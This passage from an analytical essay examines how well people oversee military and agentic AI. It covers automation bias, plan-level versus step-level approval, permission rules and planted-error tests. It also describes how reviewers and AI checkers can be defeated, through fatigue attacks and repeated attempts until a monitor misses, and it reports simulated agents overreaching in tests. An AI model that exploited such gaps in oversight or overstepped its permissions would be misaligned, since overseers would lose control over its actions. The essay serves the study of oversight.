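Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. When the AI was wrong and people could verify the answer themselves, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, skill at the task and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young people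 in the public sample changed theirs almost equally often for both.

This result is encouraging for the people who will soon serve in the lower tiers. But West Point both selects and trains its cadets, so training may not fully explain the result. Also, the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common.

Another of their results appears unsound. Cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials and the public in 45 percent, which would be alarming because an officer who rejects a correct warning lets a threat through. The analysis is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy trials each and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 easy trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore appears to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed.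 A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed would count as having rejected its advice, so the 44 percent is weak evidence of aversion to AI.

Every participant also had to answer before seeing the advice, which itself guards against automation bias. An officer who opens a ranked list sees the machine's answer first and may follow it more often than these cadets did.

Much less is known about senior staff. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with noncommissioned officers, other branches of the military and mid- to late-career officers. They cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the U.S. military, but people's stated trust is a poor predictor of whether they will spot a bad target. Nobody appears to have planted errors in an AI's recommendations and counted how many generals, agency heads or ministers found them. Long experience might help them find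 errors, but they mostly read summaries prepared by others, and few of them will have used the software.

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of AI sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. The article also describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

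### Approving a plan or approving each step

Overloaded staff could save time by approving a plan once and letting software carry it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an AI agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agent planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking flights. Some participants could edit its plan, some could correct its actions one at a time, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows how often the tasks ended correctly.

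| | Software acts alone | Person supervises each action |
|---|---|---|
| Software's plan unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant, but the results for individual tasks are more informative. Three of the agent's original plans were good, and people's edits made all three worse on average. For the plan to set an alarm, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not supervise the actions. Edits helped with a flawed plan for two currency transactions. The agent had put both into one step and then carried out only one, so nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and only 10 to 13 percent succeeded with edits.

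Supervising the agent's actions helped most with a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the same plan, supervision raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this mistake, because the agent made it while carrying out the plan.

People also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. About four-fifths or more of those who saw the flawed plans but could not edit them trusted the plans. Being involved at both stages made the work more mentally demanding but didn't make people's trust more accurate. The participants were online volunteers with a short tutorial, whereas a headquarters would use experts and a much better model. Even so, editing a plan may not improve it, and an army can check by scoring plans before and after its staff edits them.

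There is better evidence that people pay attention to plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action. Some of the gap must exist because most single actions are routine. People also reject plans because they have changed their minds, so a rejection doesn't always mean that they found a mistake, but users who reject plans this often are clearly reading them.

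*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a deeper problem with approving single steps, which is that the action itself may not contain the information a reviewer needs to judge it. Even a careful reviewer who considered the strikes on the three bridges one at a time would have approved them all, and together they would have cut the town off from its hospital.

An enemy can also exploit step-by-step approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of each action as "already showing strain" and cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. In war, an enemy could set out hundreds of cheap decoys, wait until a drone crew got used to dismissing alerts, and then move a real launcher. The document's alternatives include reviewing plans beforehand, flagging irreversible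 actions and letting people redirect an agent mid-task.

A compromise is to check at a few points along the way. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 67 percent of the time. Checking after every five steps means nobody has to redo more than five. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The study found that people wanted intermediate checkpoints and accepted fewer of them when the agent was more accurate.

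Experienced users seem to arrive at something similar without instructions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. This catches only mistakes that look unusual. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. People readily noticed faulty code when a test visibly failed, but they often missed defects that passed the available checks, and remained confident. The clinic listed as a depot is a defect of this kind, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

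### When leaders' rules hand the work back

Leaders can reduce the load on reviewers by deciding in advance what software may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a small version of this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, an AI screened the actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

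The people who set rules blocked 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent for those who reviewed every action and 54 percent for those with AI screening. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw, whereas those who reviewed every action approved 40 percent. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel protected. They also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent on the rules.

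There were only 16 "never" rules, but they stopped all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. The stakes were imaginary, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later instead of assigning them at random. Still, a ministry that writes "refer difficult cases to a human" has chosen "ask", which postpones the decision and passes it to someone with less time. If leaders can't decide whether software may propose targets near a school, they should at least limit how many such cases reach each officer in a day.

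### Four remedies for inattention

The oldest suggestion is to alternate tasks, with people doing part of the work by hand to keep their skills and stay alert. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that hands work back to controllers when their vigilance drops and highlights any aircraft they haven't looked at for a while. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people who did more of the work responded faster. This supports the general idea, but it doesn't show that an hour of manual work in the morning keeps someone alert in the afternoon. A headquarters could have analysts vet a few targets each day without the software, which would also produce assessments to compare with the software's output.

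Planted errors have stronger support, at least as a way to measure attention. For the article on auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers worked in a test environment, and the swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving it did no harm. They caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An officer who spends 1.4 minutes on each target would review 50 in 70 minutes.

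Planting errors frequently may also make reviewers more attentive, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans, partly for this reason. Fifty false entries would add 5 percent to the work of reviewing 1,000 targets. The headquarters would have to make sure it removed them afterwards, or it could bomb a building that its trainers had picked as a test.

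A forced delay of five seconds for each of 1,000 targets would take only 83 minutes a day. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it or answer before seeing it. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. Staff in a hurry would probably look for ways around them. A delay also adds no information, and better displays don't always help people use the information they have. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

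The strongest results come from using a second AI as the checker. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the company had planted for testers, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. But Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it would no longer ask users by default to approve each action. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been protecting their own work. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, though, the checker would still have caught more than twice as many as those users.

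Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that the checker is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still misses 11 percent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker, and after improvements it still missed 7 percent of those attacks. An enemy would keep trying until it found an attack that the checker missed. Anthropic's account of the experiment also leaves out how often the checker blocked harmless commands. That rate would matter to an army because a checker could catch every bad target by rejecting all targets, and the army would then miss real threats.

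In the same experiment, tired humans added little to the checker. The checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16. Together, the humans and the checker caught 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the checker alone. An officer who rereads the entries an AI has just read will probably add about as little. The officer would do more good by using those hours to find information the AI lacks.
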